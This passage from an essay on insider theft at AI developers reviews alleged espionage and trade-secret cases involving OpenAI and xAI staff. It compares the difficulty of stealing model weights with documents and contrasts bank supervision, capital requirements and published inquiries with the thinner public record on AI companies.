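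On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in that room. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

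OpenAI announced that it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). In November, prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI's statement came a month earlier, so it does not establish what those files contained.

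Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country in October (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). A magistrate kept him in custody on 19 October (EconoTimes, *Judge Keeps Former OpenAI Engineer Alfozan in Custody in Recorder Case*, 2026), but he was later released on a $1 million bond. By 3 December prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke the bond. His lawyer replied that he was complying with all the conditions (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

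xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Xuechen Li, a former researcher, of misappropriating trade secrets, breaching his contract, illegally accessing computers and committing fraud. xAI says he took secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI, and that he admitted this in writing with his lawyer present. He resigned three days after selling about $7 million of company shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). These are a company's claims in a civil case and do not establish that he took weights.

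xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed that case, then dismissed it again after xAI filed a new version in March 2026. She described OpenAI's questions to Li about his past projects as a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. That ruling concerned what OpenAI did, and leaves open what Li took.

A grand jury has also indicted three Silicon Valley engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. They allegedly sent confidential data to Iran and other places, according to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

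Documents are much easier to steal than weights. Ding's 2,000 pages would probably pass through a 10-megabyte limit in under a minute. An employee can also photograph a confidential memo, but a 2-terabyte model would take 400 million photographs of a screen if each captured 5,000 bytes. This difference may partly explain why the known cases involve documents and conversations. It is also possible that a theft of weights has gone unnoticed, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

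These cases suggest a wider range of motives than the banks faced. Ding wanted to build a business. Williams's stolen exploits went to a Russian broker that openly advertises to customers including the Russian government. If prosecutors are right about Alfozan, a state may have been involved from the start.

An employee may also be coerced into helping steal weights. Anthropic lists this among the ways attackers might reach its weights, though it does not claim that its controls would stop an insider whom a state has compromised. Changing bonuses or watching for unusual profits will not protect an employee whose family is under threat, but a confidential way to report the threat might, if the employee trusts the company to help.

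### Supervisors, capital and published inquiries

Banks also had outside supervisors, which AI developers mostly lack. Supervisors could enter a bank, inspect its records and order changes before anyone lost money. Their inspections were far from sufficient, since French supervisors inspected Société Générale 17 times in two years without finding Kerviel's hidden trades. But a bank's managers at least had to explain their controls to someone who had seen other banks. The European Union and California now have rules on protecting weights, but their regulators have far less experience than bank supervisors.

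Capital requirements are harder to copy. A bank has to fund part of its business with its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. Daiwa and Société Générale had enough capital to survive their traders' losses, but Barings did not.

A requirement like this works because a trading loss falls on the bank first and has a definite size. Much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on strangers, such as the victims of an attack that the model helped someone plan. A well-funded developer could compensate some of them, and having to insure against such claims might make the developer more careful. But nobody has a good way to calculate how much a developer should set aside, because the damage has no market price.

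Banks have also had decades of published inquiries to learn from. The reports on Barings, Allfirst, Société Générale and UBS describe which clerk asked which question, what the trader answered and why nobody pursued the matter further. Other banks could test whether their own staff would have accepted the same answers.

The public record on AI companies consists mainly of indictments, lawsuits, press releases and company statements. These describe what an employee took, or allegedly took, but contain much less about which controls failed. Even Ding's 11-day trial was about whether he was guilty, not whether Google should have caught him in 2022. Other developers therefore have little public information to help them avoid the same failure, and a company that discovers a theft has commercial and security reasons not to publish more.
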